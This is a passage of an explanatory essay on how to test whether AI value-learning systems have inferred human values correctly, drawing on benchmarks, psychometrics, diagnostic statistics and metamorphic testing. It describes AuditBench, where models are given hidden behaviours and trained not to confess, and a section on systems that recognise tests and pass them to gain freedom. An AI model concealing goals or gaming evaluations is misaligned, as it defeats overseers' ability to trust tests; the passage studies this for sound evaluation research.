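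The test is simplest when reward is a weighted sum of features that the human and the robot both recognise. In one example, a robot crosses an island made of coloured squares. The human gives 50 points for reaching the green square, −1 for each white one and −50 for each blue one, which is water. Every state in which one action is better than another sets a condition on the robot's weights w′:

w′ · (features expected after the better action − features expected after the worse one) > 0

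Many of these conditions are redundant, and a standard calculation removes them. On the island, two questions are enough: whether the robot would rather finish at the green square than cross more white ones, and whether it would rather cross white squares than blue ones. A robot that disliked blue squares half as much as white ones would fail the second question. One whose weights were all ten times the human's would pass both, as it should.

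For two answers to be enough, the robot must choose rationally by some reward function built from the shared features, and its answers must reflect the function it acts on. The tester must also already know the human's reward function, which is what a value-learning system is supposed to find. The test can therefore check robots against that function but can't discover it.

Even a tester who knows the correct values can't confirm exact alignment just by watching what the robot does. Brown and colleagues prove that no finite number of observed actions is enough without further assumptions. A robot that moves at random among four directions, one of them correct, has about a one in a million chance of choosing correctly ten times in a row. More observations reduce that chance but never bring it to zero.

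A tester with complete control over the robot's surroundings could do far more. Suppose rewards are scaled from 0 for the worst state to 1 for the best, and an afternoon in the orchard is worth 0.6. In one artificial world, the robot can stay in the orchard or accept a gamble with a 55 per cent chance of the best state and a 45 per cent chance of the worst. It should stay. In a second world, the chance of the best state is 65 per cent, and it should gamble. If the robot makes both of these choices, its own value for the orchard lies between 0.55 and 0.65.

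With gambles like these for every state, two artificial worlds are enough to verify approximate alignment in all environments that share the same states and rewards. When γ is 0.99, the total loss stays below 10 points out of a possible 100 if the error in each state is at most 0.05. However, calling this "two questions" understates the work, since each one requires checking what the robot would do in every state.

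### What happened with human testers

Brown and colleagues then considered testers who can't write down their reward function and can only say which of two outcomes they prefer. In a driving simulator, a program asked for preferences between pairs of drives, inferred a range of likely reward functions from the answers, and kept the most useful questions as a test. When another program with a known reward function answered in place of a person, the best tests classified every candidate correctly, one of them using only six of the 100 questions.

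The researchers also ran a small pilot with their own preferences, in which accuracy peaked at 72 per cent. They had tried to balance the good and bad candidates, so guessing would have been right about half the time. No answer key existed for their own values, so they made one by looking at the drive that each candidate reward function recommended and labelling the function as aligned if the drive looked reasonable. They call this procedure "unjustified", because a function can recommend a reasonable drive and still be wrong about situations that a reasonable driver rarely reaches.

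The fall from 100 to 72 per cent is therefore hard to interpret. People may answer less consistently than programs, or the features may have left out something the researchers cared about. The test may also have often been right when the labels were wrong. Once people replaced the program, the known-value test became a plausibility check, and the 72 per cent measures agreement between two imperfect judgements.

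### Value or habit?

Suppose a patient keeps choosing doctors who take time to explain the treatment, and by coincidence they are all family doctors. An AI assistant could infer that she wants explanations or that she wants family doctors. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) creates coincidences like this on purpose, then separates the two features to find out which pattern language models follow.

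They distinguished *deep values*, which people want to have on reflection, from *shallow preferences* such as a taste for formal language. They took the deep values from a philosopher's list of moral duties and a psychological theory of basic values. In one case, a user choosing legal software always prefers a program that avoids harm and gives frequent feedback over one that corrects past errors and gives little feedback. After seeing 5, 20 or 40 such choices, the model has to predict the user's choice when the pairing is reversed, so that the program that avoids harm gives little feedback and the one that corrects past errors gives frequent feedback. Each model answered about 12,000 questions of this kind.

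The middle column of the table shows how often each model predicted that the user would follow the deep value. For the last column, the researchers told the models to go by the user's underlying values if these conflicted with shallow preferences, and used a smaller sample of questions.

| Model | Followed the value | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 23% | 27% |
| GPT-4.1 | 24% | 30% |
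| Llama 3 70B | 24% | 25% |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 29% |
| GPT-4o mini | 27% | 28% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 34% | 37% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 35% | 38% |
| Llama 3 8B | 37% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 40% | 44% |

The average was 30 per cent, and every model scored below the 50 per cent that guessing would produce. Larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones overall, and asking models to reason step by step lowered the average to 25 per cent. All nine models are old by now, so these scores are weak evidence about current systems.

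More examples made almost no difference. One should expect this, because each additional choice supports the value and the habit equally, just as each additional dinner supported every row of the dessert table. A low score therefore shows which explanation the model favours when the evidence fits both, not that the model has misread the evidence. Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that predicting the value-based choice isn't always reasonable. The results with the instruction are more worrying, because the instruction removed any doubt about what the researchers wanted.

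The researchers checked their materials on people in three studies. Participants could tell the chosen shallow preferences from deep values about 91 per cent of the time. When other participants were told which value a user held, they predicted the matching choice in 91 per cent of 200 trials. Another group matched options to their descriptions in 98 per cent of 210 trials. Models did about as well on the last two tasks, scoring 95 and 99 per cent. The models could apply a value they were told, so their difficulty was in working out the value from the choices.

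However, none of the three studies gave people the main task. People might follow the value 80 per cent of the time, or they might also score 30, in which case the models would be guessing as people ordinarily do. Until somebody runs that experiment, researchers can use the benchmark to compare models with each other but not with the people whose values they are supposed to learn.

### Searching for a planted motive

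Experimenters can also plant a behaviour in a model and see whether an investigator finds it. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) did this on a large scale in *AuditBench*, using a method partly taken from Marks and colleagues (2025). The *AuditBench* researchers gave each copy of a language model one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or secret loyalty to a country. Some copies learned the behaviour from example conversations and others from invented documents that described it. The researchers then used one of two methods to train each copy not to confess, which produced 56 models in total.

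The investigator was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned each target model at length and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. The researchers counted a run as a success if any guess was right. With ordinary conversation alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best additional tool raised this to 58.0 per cent by having a second program write many varied text openings for the target to continue, outside the usual chat format.

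These averages combine very different results for different behaviours. In ordinary conversation, the investigator recognised a planted concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a habit of deferring to users in only 17. When it also had summaries of conversations from an automated auditing program, the figures were 37 and 41. The average for either approach therefore doesn't show which behaviours it tends to miss.

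How the researchers had planted the behaviour also mattered. The best tool succeeded in more than 80 per cent of runs on models that had learned it from documents, but helped much less with models that had learned it from conversations. Tools that read or alter a model's internal state, like the decoders described earlier, raised success from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the document-trained models with the weaker training against confession. They made almost no difference on the corresponding conversation-trained models. Some tools produced good evidence that the investigator failed to use.

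Known values can also be used to measure the tests themselves, and the results are a reason to be cautious about the tests. All 56 models had a planted habit, and the investigator knew this, so the success rates don't show how often it would report a habit in a model that had none. A planted habit is also a simpler target than the values a system might infer about a person, which could be wrong in thousands of small ways.

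### From artificial agents to people

An artificial agent makes only the mistakes that its designers thought of. Suppose researchers simulate 10,000 restaurant customers who choose dessert by the Boltzmann formula with a known b, and a learner that assumes the same formula recovers all 10,000 utility functions. This result shows that the program works as intended. It gives very little evidence that the learner could infer the values of the woman who asks the waiter not to bring the menu, because no simulated customer could do that.

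Researchers can make the trial harder by having different people write the agents and build the learner. One team could give its agents false beliefs, habits or a tendency to give in to immediate temptation, without telling the other team which. Sheshadri and colleagues did something similar when they developed their tools on only 6 of the 14 behaviours. A learner that copes with mistakes its designers didn't expect deserves more trust than one that copes with the mistakes they built it to handle. But people still have to invent all the mistakes, and the identifiability theorems don't establish how far real human mistakes differ from the invented ones.

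An intermediate trial could use people. Experimenters could pay volunteers for each apple they collect in a game and check whether the system infers the payment rule. The volunteers would make human mistakes while pursuing a goal that the experimenters had set. But they would also want other things, such as to finish early or impress the experimenters, so the payment rule would not fully describe what they value.

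More fundamentally, human values may not have the form these tests require. EPIC and STARC measure the distance between two functions, and the driver's test requires a weighted sum of features that both sides recognise. If a person would settle on different goals depending on which moral argument she heard first, no single function describes her values, so EPIC and STARC have no second function to compare. It is also unclear which features would represent the wish that ghosts be happy.

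Gleave and colleagues suggest two ways to use their measure when the true function is unavailable. Researchers could learn a stand-in from a large amount of human data and compare other learned functions with it. If the stand-in is within ε of the true function, then a function at distance x from the stand-in is within x + ε of the true function, but nobody knows ε for people. Researchers could also compare functions learned by several methods and favour the largest group that agrees. This helps if the methods fail in different ways, but if they all assume that people choose nearly optimally, they may agree about the smoker and all be wrong.

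### What failure is worth

These objections apply when a method succeeds on known agents. A failure is more informative, because an artificial agent is usually the easier case. It has one utility function, it doesn't change its mind after an argument, and the experimenters can let it act for as long as they like. If a method can't recover what a simulated apple picker wants under these conditions, we have no reason to trust what it infers about a human grocer.

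A trial on simulated agents is fair only if the agents satisfy the method's own assumptions. A learner designed around human psychology, for example, might assume that agents procrastinate and feel regret, and so infer the wrong values for an agent that does neither. That failure would not show that the learner misreads people. When the agents do satisfy the assumptions, a failure cannot be blamed on such a mismatch.

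Tests of values can fail in the same way. If a check passes a learner whose inferred values experimenters have deliberately reversed, testers should stop treating a pass as evidence that a learner hasn't reversed the values of real people. They can find this out in an afternoon by using simulated customers whose preferences they wrote themselves.

Suppose researchers have 20 candidate methods, 5 of which would work on people, and trials on agents with known values eliminate 12 of the 15 bad methods and none of the good ones. A method chosen at random from the remaining 8 has a 5 in 8 chance of working, up from 1 in 4 before the trials. The 3 remaining bad methods fail only on people, so repeating the trials would not eliminate them.

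## How much do several inconclusive tests tell together?

None of these tests can prove that a system has inferred people's values correctly, but a tester can run all of them. How much evidence several passes provide depends on whether a system that is wrong about those values but passes one test will probably pass the others too.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that testers think there is a 10 per cent chance that a system has inferred the right values. A system with the right values would pass any one test 95 per cent of the time, failing only when judges or decoders make mistakes. A system with the wrong values that is plausible enough to be tested would pass 60 per cent of the time. Each pass multiplies the odds that the system is right by 0.95/0.60, or about 1.58, and each failure multiplies them by 0.05/0.40, or one eighth.

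The table covers 1,000 such systems, 100 of which are right. Tests are independent if passing one makes passing another no more likely, both among the right systems and among the wrong ones.

| Result | Right systems with this result | Wrong systems with this result | Chance that such a system is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pass | 95 | 540 | 15% |
| Three passes, independent tests | 86 | 194 | 31% |
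| Three passes, tests that share every fault | 95 | 540 | 15% |
| One failure | 5 | 360 | 1.4% |

If the tests share every fault, the second and third add nothing. Sharing only some faults is nearly as bad. If a wrong system that passes the first test has a 90 per cent chance of passing each of the others, three passes raise the chance that the system is right only to about 16 per cent.

Evidence adds up slowly even when the tests are independent. A system would have to pass 12 in a row to bring the chance that it is right above 95 per cent, and only 54 per cent of right systems would manage that. It takes five independent passes to offset a single failure.

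This result depends heavily on the 60 per cent figure. If wrong systems passed 90 per cent of the time, three independent passes would raise the chance that a system is right from 10 to only about 12 per cent. Testers can measure how often wrong systems pass when the subjects are artificial agents with known values, but they don't know how close that rate is to the rate for people.

The calculation also assumes that the designers didn't keep revising the system until it passed. If they did, the chance stays at about 10 per cent, because nearly every system passes in the end.

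### One mistake, many passes

Suppose a man eats alone at a restaurant every evening. He would like company but is too shy to ask for it. The system's rationality model assumes that people do roughly what they want, so the system infers that he prefers to be alone.

The system predicts that a man will eat alone tomorrow, and he does. The testers then run a simulation in which an assistant always books him a corner table. The simulation's world model was trained on recordings of the same man, so the simulated man comes back every evening and never complains. A decoder adds the caption "He is enjoying a quiet meal." The judges see a calm man with a book and approve.

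Next, the testers show the system a recording in which a waiter turns away a stranger who wanted to share the man's table. The system estimates that the waiter did the man a small favour, and the judges agree. Finally, they test the system on simulated diners who do what they want, and it correctly recovers their values.

The system has passed every test despite making the same mistake in each. The predictions and the simulation come from the same world model, and the simulated diners fit the faulty rationality model. The judges also tend to assume that someone who always eats alone likes it that way, so they aren't an independent check either. If the system learned about people partly from human judgements, it may have acquired the assumption from people like them.

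Testers can reduce this overlap by using a world model from another team or judges who know the man well. Even without these changes, some faults will show up. For example, a hidden camera would show that the system was wrong about where the apples were, even if the simulation looked pleasant. So the true figure for three passes is probably between 15 and 31 per cent, but nobody knows where in that range.

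### How psychologists validate a test

Psychologists have a similar problem with traits such as anxiety, which they can't observe directly. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) calls such a trait a construct. It describes how, when no available standard is fully valid, investigators can check whether the construct explains a whole pattern of results.

In their example, scores on a test have a correlation of 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. The test might measure anxiety or academic ambition, so the investigators look for more evidence. The scores also correlate with how tense the students' fraternity brothers think they are (0.45) and with how badly their thinking suffers under electric shocks (0.55). If the test measured ambition, the scores should also correlate with social class and career aims. They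 hardly do, so it is fairly safe to reject ambition as the explanation.

Testers could treat the lonely diner the same way. A man who prefers solitude would turn down invitations, while a shy man who wants company might accept them. Testers therefore learn more from recordings of how he responds to invitations than from recordings of another hundred dinners alone. If a test of this kind passed 95 per cent of right systems and only 10 per cent of wrong ones, a single pass would raise the chance that the system is right from 10 to about 51 per cent, more than three ordinary passes would. To design such a test, though, the testers must first think of shyness as a possible explanation.

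Cronbach and Meehl wrote that a construct tested this way is "at best adopted, never demonstrated to be 'correct.'" People also have to agree on what the construct means. If one psychologist counts only open attacks as aggression and another includes repressed hostility, evidence that convinces the second that a test is valid may convince the first that it is invalid. The same could happen with the smoker if one tester is looking for the desires he has and another for the ones he endorses.

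Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, showed how a shared method can produce agreement by itself. They advised researchers to measure several traits, each by several methods. In one of their examples, from a 1934 study of schoolchildren, the children's ratings of each other's courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74. But the courtesy ratings correlated at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The ratings seem to have depended largely on something common to the method, perhaps a general impression of each child.

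Campbell and Fiske define reliability as agreement between very similar methods and validity as agreement between very different ones. They regard independence as a matter of degree. By this standard, a system's agreement with simulations from its own world model is closer to evidence of reliability than of validity.

They also point out that two measures can agree too closely. If a system's estimate of how much each person values solitude exactly tracks the number of evenings that person spends alone, the system has probably measured a habit rather than a value.

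### Estimating error rates without an answer key

Doctors evaluating a new diagnostic test often have only an older, imperfect test to compare it with. *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (Hui and Walter, 1980) describes a way to estimate how often each test is wrong without knowing who is ill, by giving both tests to everyone in two populations, one of which has a higher rate of the disease.

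There are six unknowns: the share of people who are ill in each population (θ₁ and θ₂), the rate at which each test gives a positive result for healthy people (α₁ and α₂), and the rate at which each gives a negative result for ill people (β₁ and β₂). In population g, for example, the share of people who test positive on both tests should be

θ_g(1 − β₁)(1 − β₂) + (1 − θ_g)α₁α₂

The first term covers ill people and the second covers healthy people with two false positives. Each population has four possible combinations of results, and their shares add up to 1, so only three are independent. Two populations therefore give six equations for the six unknowns.

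Hui and Walter applied this to two skin tests for tuberculosis, the Mantoux and the Tine, with data on 555 people from a school district and 1,322 from a sanatorium. They estimated that 2.7 per cent of the first group and 71.7 per cent of the second were infected, and that the Mantoux missed 3.4 per cent of infections and the Tine 3.1 per cent. The researchers who collected the sanatorium data had also given both tests to 362 patients with tuberculosis confirmed by bacterial culture. In those patients, the Mantoux missed 3.0 per cent and the Tine 3.3 per cent.

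The equations have a second solution, in which the ill and healthy people are swapped and both tests are usually wrong. Hui and Walter exclude it by assuming that the older test is better than chance. Anyone testing a system that infers values has to make a similar assumption to exclude the possibility that a restaurant customer always orders what she likes less.

In principle, testers could use Hui and Walter's method on several hundred value-learning systems from two design teams, with prediction and human approval as the two tests. But the method assumes that the tests make independent errors. Hui and Walter thought this reasonable for tests with unrelated bases, such as an X-ray and a blood test. Tests that share a world model and a set of judges don't have unrelated bases.

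Suppose 10 per cent of one team's systems are right and 50 per cent of the other's, and that right and wrong systems pass each test at the same rates as before. If the two tests share every fault, they agree about every system, and they pass 63.5 per cent of the first team's systems and 77.5 per cent of the second's. The equations fit perfect agreement only if neither test ever makes a mistake, so the testers would conclude that 63.5 per cent of the first team's systems were right, when only 10 per cent are.

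Statisticians have tried to detect this problem from the results alone. Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024), in *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, simulated about half a million sets of results from four tests, two of which tended to make the same mistakes on ill people. The standard checks picked out that pair only 10 to 12 per cent of the time, and wrongly picked out the other two tests 50 to 65 per cent of the time. The method also tended to overestimate how many ill people the two related tests detected.

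Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, recommend allowing for errors shared between tests even when researchers aren't sure they exist. In their simulations, four tests worked in a similar way and a fifth, a laboratory culture, worked differently. They found that treating the imperfect culture as perfect badly distorted the estimates for the other tests. Testers who treat people's approval as a perfect measure of their values risk the same distortion.

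### Checking how outputs relate

Checking that an angle and its negative have the same cosine is an example of metamorphic testing. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) introduced the method as a way to look for faults without a test oracle. The tester changes an input in a way that should have a known effect on the output, then runs the program again. For example, the shortest route between two points in a large network of two-way roads may be unknown, but its length must be the same in both directions.

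Chen and colleagues also show how a correct answer can hide a fault. Their example is a program that searches a sorted list by looking at the middle number and then moving to the half that should contain the target. A mistake in the code makes it skip a number whenever it moves right. When it searches for 25 in the list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40, it starts at 15, skips 18 and finds 25 in the correct place. A tester who asked only for 25 would find no fault. With the method, the tester also searches for the neighbouring numbers, 18 and 40, and the program reports that neither is in the list.

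Testers of a value-learning system could change the person's name in a recording of a dinner, or show the same dinner from another camera angle. If neither change reveals anything new about what the diner wants, the system should infer the same values.

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (Van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) reports a fault found in this way. The researchers collected 2,939 dilemmas from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, and had four language models judge who was to blame. Small changes, such as a different time of day, altered 7.5 per cent of the verdicts, which is no more than noise, since the models changed 4 to 13 per cent of their verdicts when they judged the same text again. But when the researchers retold the story in the third person, or in the first person without the forum's usual language, 24.3 per cent of the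 verdicts changed. Two reviewers checked 100 altered dilemmas and agreed that all of them kept the underlying conflict.

The models' verdicts therefore depended partly on how someone had told the story. A value-learning system with this fault might estimate the diner's loss differently depending on whether he or the waiter described the evening. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva point out that these cases have no defined correct verdict, so the test shows an inconsistency but not which verdict to trust.

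Some apparent failures are false alarms, because a small change in wording can change the meaning. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) reports an average failure rate of 18 per cent in about 560,000 metamorphic tests on three older language models, but notes that the ambiguity of language makes false alarms hard to avoid. A real failure can also be hard to repair, since its cause may lie among billions of learned numbers rather than in a particular line of code.

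Metamorphic tests can miss even the largest fault, such as a system reversing everybody's utilities on Freeman's scale. If the correct utilities don't change when the testers move the camera, the reversed ones don't change either, so the system would pass every test of this kind.

### Comparing separately built systems

Testers can also have two teams build systems separately, then compare the results. Suppose one team's system learns only from film of the restaurant, and the other's also reads the man's messages to his sister, in which he complains of being lonely. The first infers that he wants solitude and the second that he wants company. At least one of them is wrong, and the testers can tell this without knowing what he wants. If neither team had used the messages, both systems might have inferred that he wanted solitude, and the testers would have missed the fault.

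Agreement between systems can be strong evidence that they are right if they err independently. Suppose two independent systems each have a 10 per cent chance of being right and otherwise give one of 100 equally likely wrong answers. If they agree, there is about a 55 per cent chance that they are right, because two wrong systems would rarely give the same answer.

But some mistakes are much more likely than others. Suppose each system has a 45 per cent chance of making one popular mistake, such as taking shyness for a love of solitude, and a 45 per cent chance of giving one of the other 99 wrong answers. Most agreements are now between two systems that made the popular mistake, so agreement lowers the chance that they are right from 10 per cent to about 5.

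### If the system recognises the test

A capable system might realise it is being tested and behave differently. Evaluations published since 2025 have found that leading language models can often distinguish tests from ordinary use, although how often they do so varies widely with the model and the kind of test.

The risk of deception comes from a system that recognizes a test, has the wrong goals, and expects that passing will give it more freedom to pursue them. A system that only predicts recordings may have no reason to treat a test differently, even if it recognizes one.

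Suppose a wrong system of this kind recognises half of all tests and always passes those, while still passing the rest 60 per cent of the time. Its overall pass rate rises to 80 per cent. Three passes then raise the chance that the values are right from 10 per cent to about 16 per cent, instead of 31 per cent, even if the tests are otherwise independent. If the system recognised 90 per cent of tests, it would pass 96 per cent of the time, slightly more often than a right system, and testers would learn almost nothing from a pass or a failure.

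The system could easily recognise several of the tests. A simulated restaurant with a few simple customers looks nothing like a real one, and two nearly identical recordings in a row suggest that someone is checking for consistency. Testers can make the tests look more like ordinary use by mixing them with routine requests and spreading related cases over several weeks.

A test's format can also affect the result when there is no sign of deception. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva kept the dilemmas the same but changed how they asked for a verdict, for example by requesting the explanation first or moving the instructions. Only 67.6 per cent of verdicts agreed between the structured formats. A system that gives the right answer in a structured test may therefore give a different one when somebody asks it for advice.

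### Could a long record earn trust?

People in online discussions of value learning disagree about whether tests could ever justify relying on a system like this. One participant argued that if a procedure for extracting someone's values is wrong, nothing will reveal the mistake. In this participant's view, short-term predictions of behaviour can at least be checked against what people do, but a designer of value learning would have to get human psychology right on the first attempt.

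Another participant agreed that testing is very hard but thought some of it was possible. Testers could describe simple scenarios in exact mathematical terms and have a very capable mathematical system calculate which the inferred utility function ranks higher. For example, a function that ranks a world where ten people are ill and alone above one where they are well and have company has presumably gone wrong. This test needs no learned simulator or decoder, so it avoids some of the shared faults. The participant acknowledged that it works only for scenarios simple enough to write out, and that a function could rank all of those sensibly and still rank something terrible highest in a real town.

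The same participant argued that such tests would be worth more if there were already good theoretical reasons to trust the function. The calculation supports this. If theory justified starting at 50 per cent instead of 10, three independent passes would raise the chance to about 80 per cent instead of 31. So the disagreement is mostly about whether anyone could have a theory of human error good enough to justify starting at 50 per cent.

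In another discussion, someone with software testing experience asked how people could accept a machine's account of their wants over their own. If the machine attributes an appalling desire to a man and he denies it, the tester argued, the machine may be right or it may have a bug. The tester would trust it over introspection only after its method had given better results for decades. An opponent replied that designers should rely on theory to make the system correct, and test the theory's assumptions where they can.

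People can come to trust a measure more than the judgements they first used to check it. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of the thermometer, which people trusted at first because it roughly agreed with their sense of hot and cold. Later, people trusted it more than that sense because different observers got the same readings, samples of a material melted at nearly the same temperature, and physicists developed a theory of heat that explained why.

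A value-learning system would need a comparable record in cases where it disagreed with people about themselves. Suppose it tells the lonely diner that he would be happier at a shared table. He doubts it, tries it for a month and says that the system was right. Many results like this would be good evidence, particularly if the system had written down its predictions beforehand. But somebody still has to interpret his report, and a month of company may have changed what he wants instead of revealing what he wanted before. The record would also cover only choices he could safely try and reverse, so it would be weak evidence about whether he should trust the system's advice to sell his house and leave the country.
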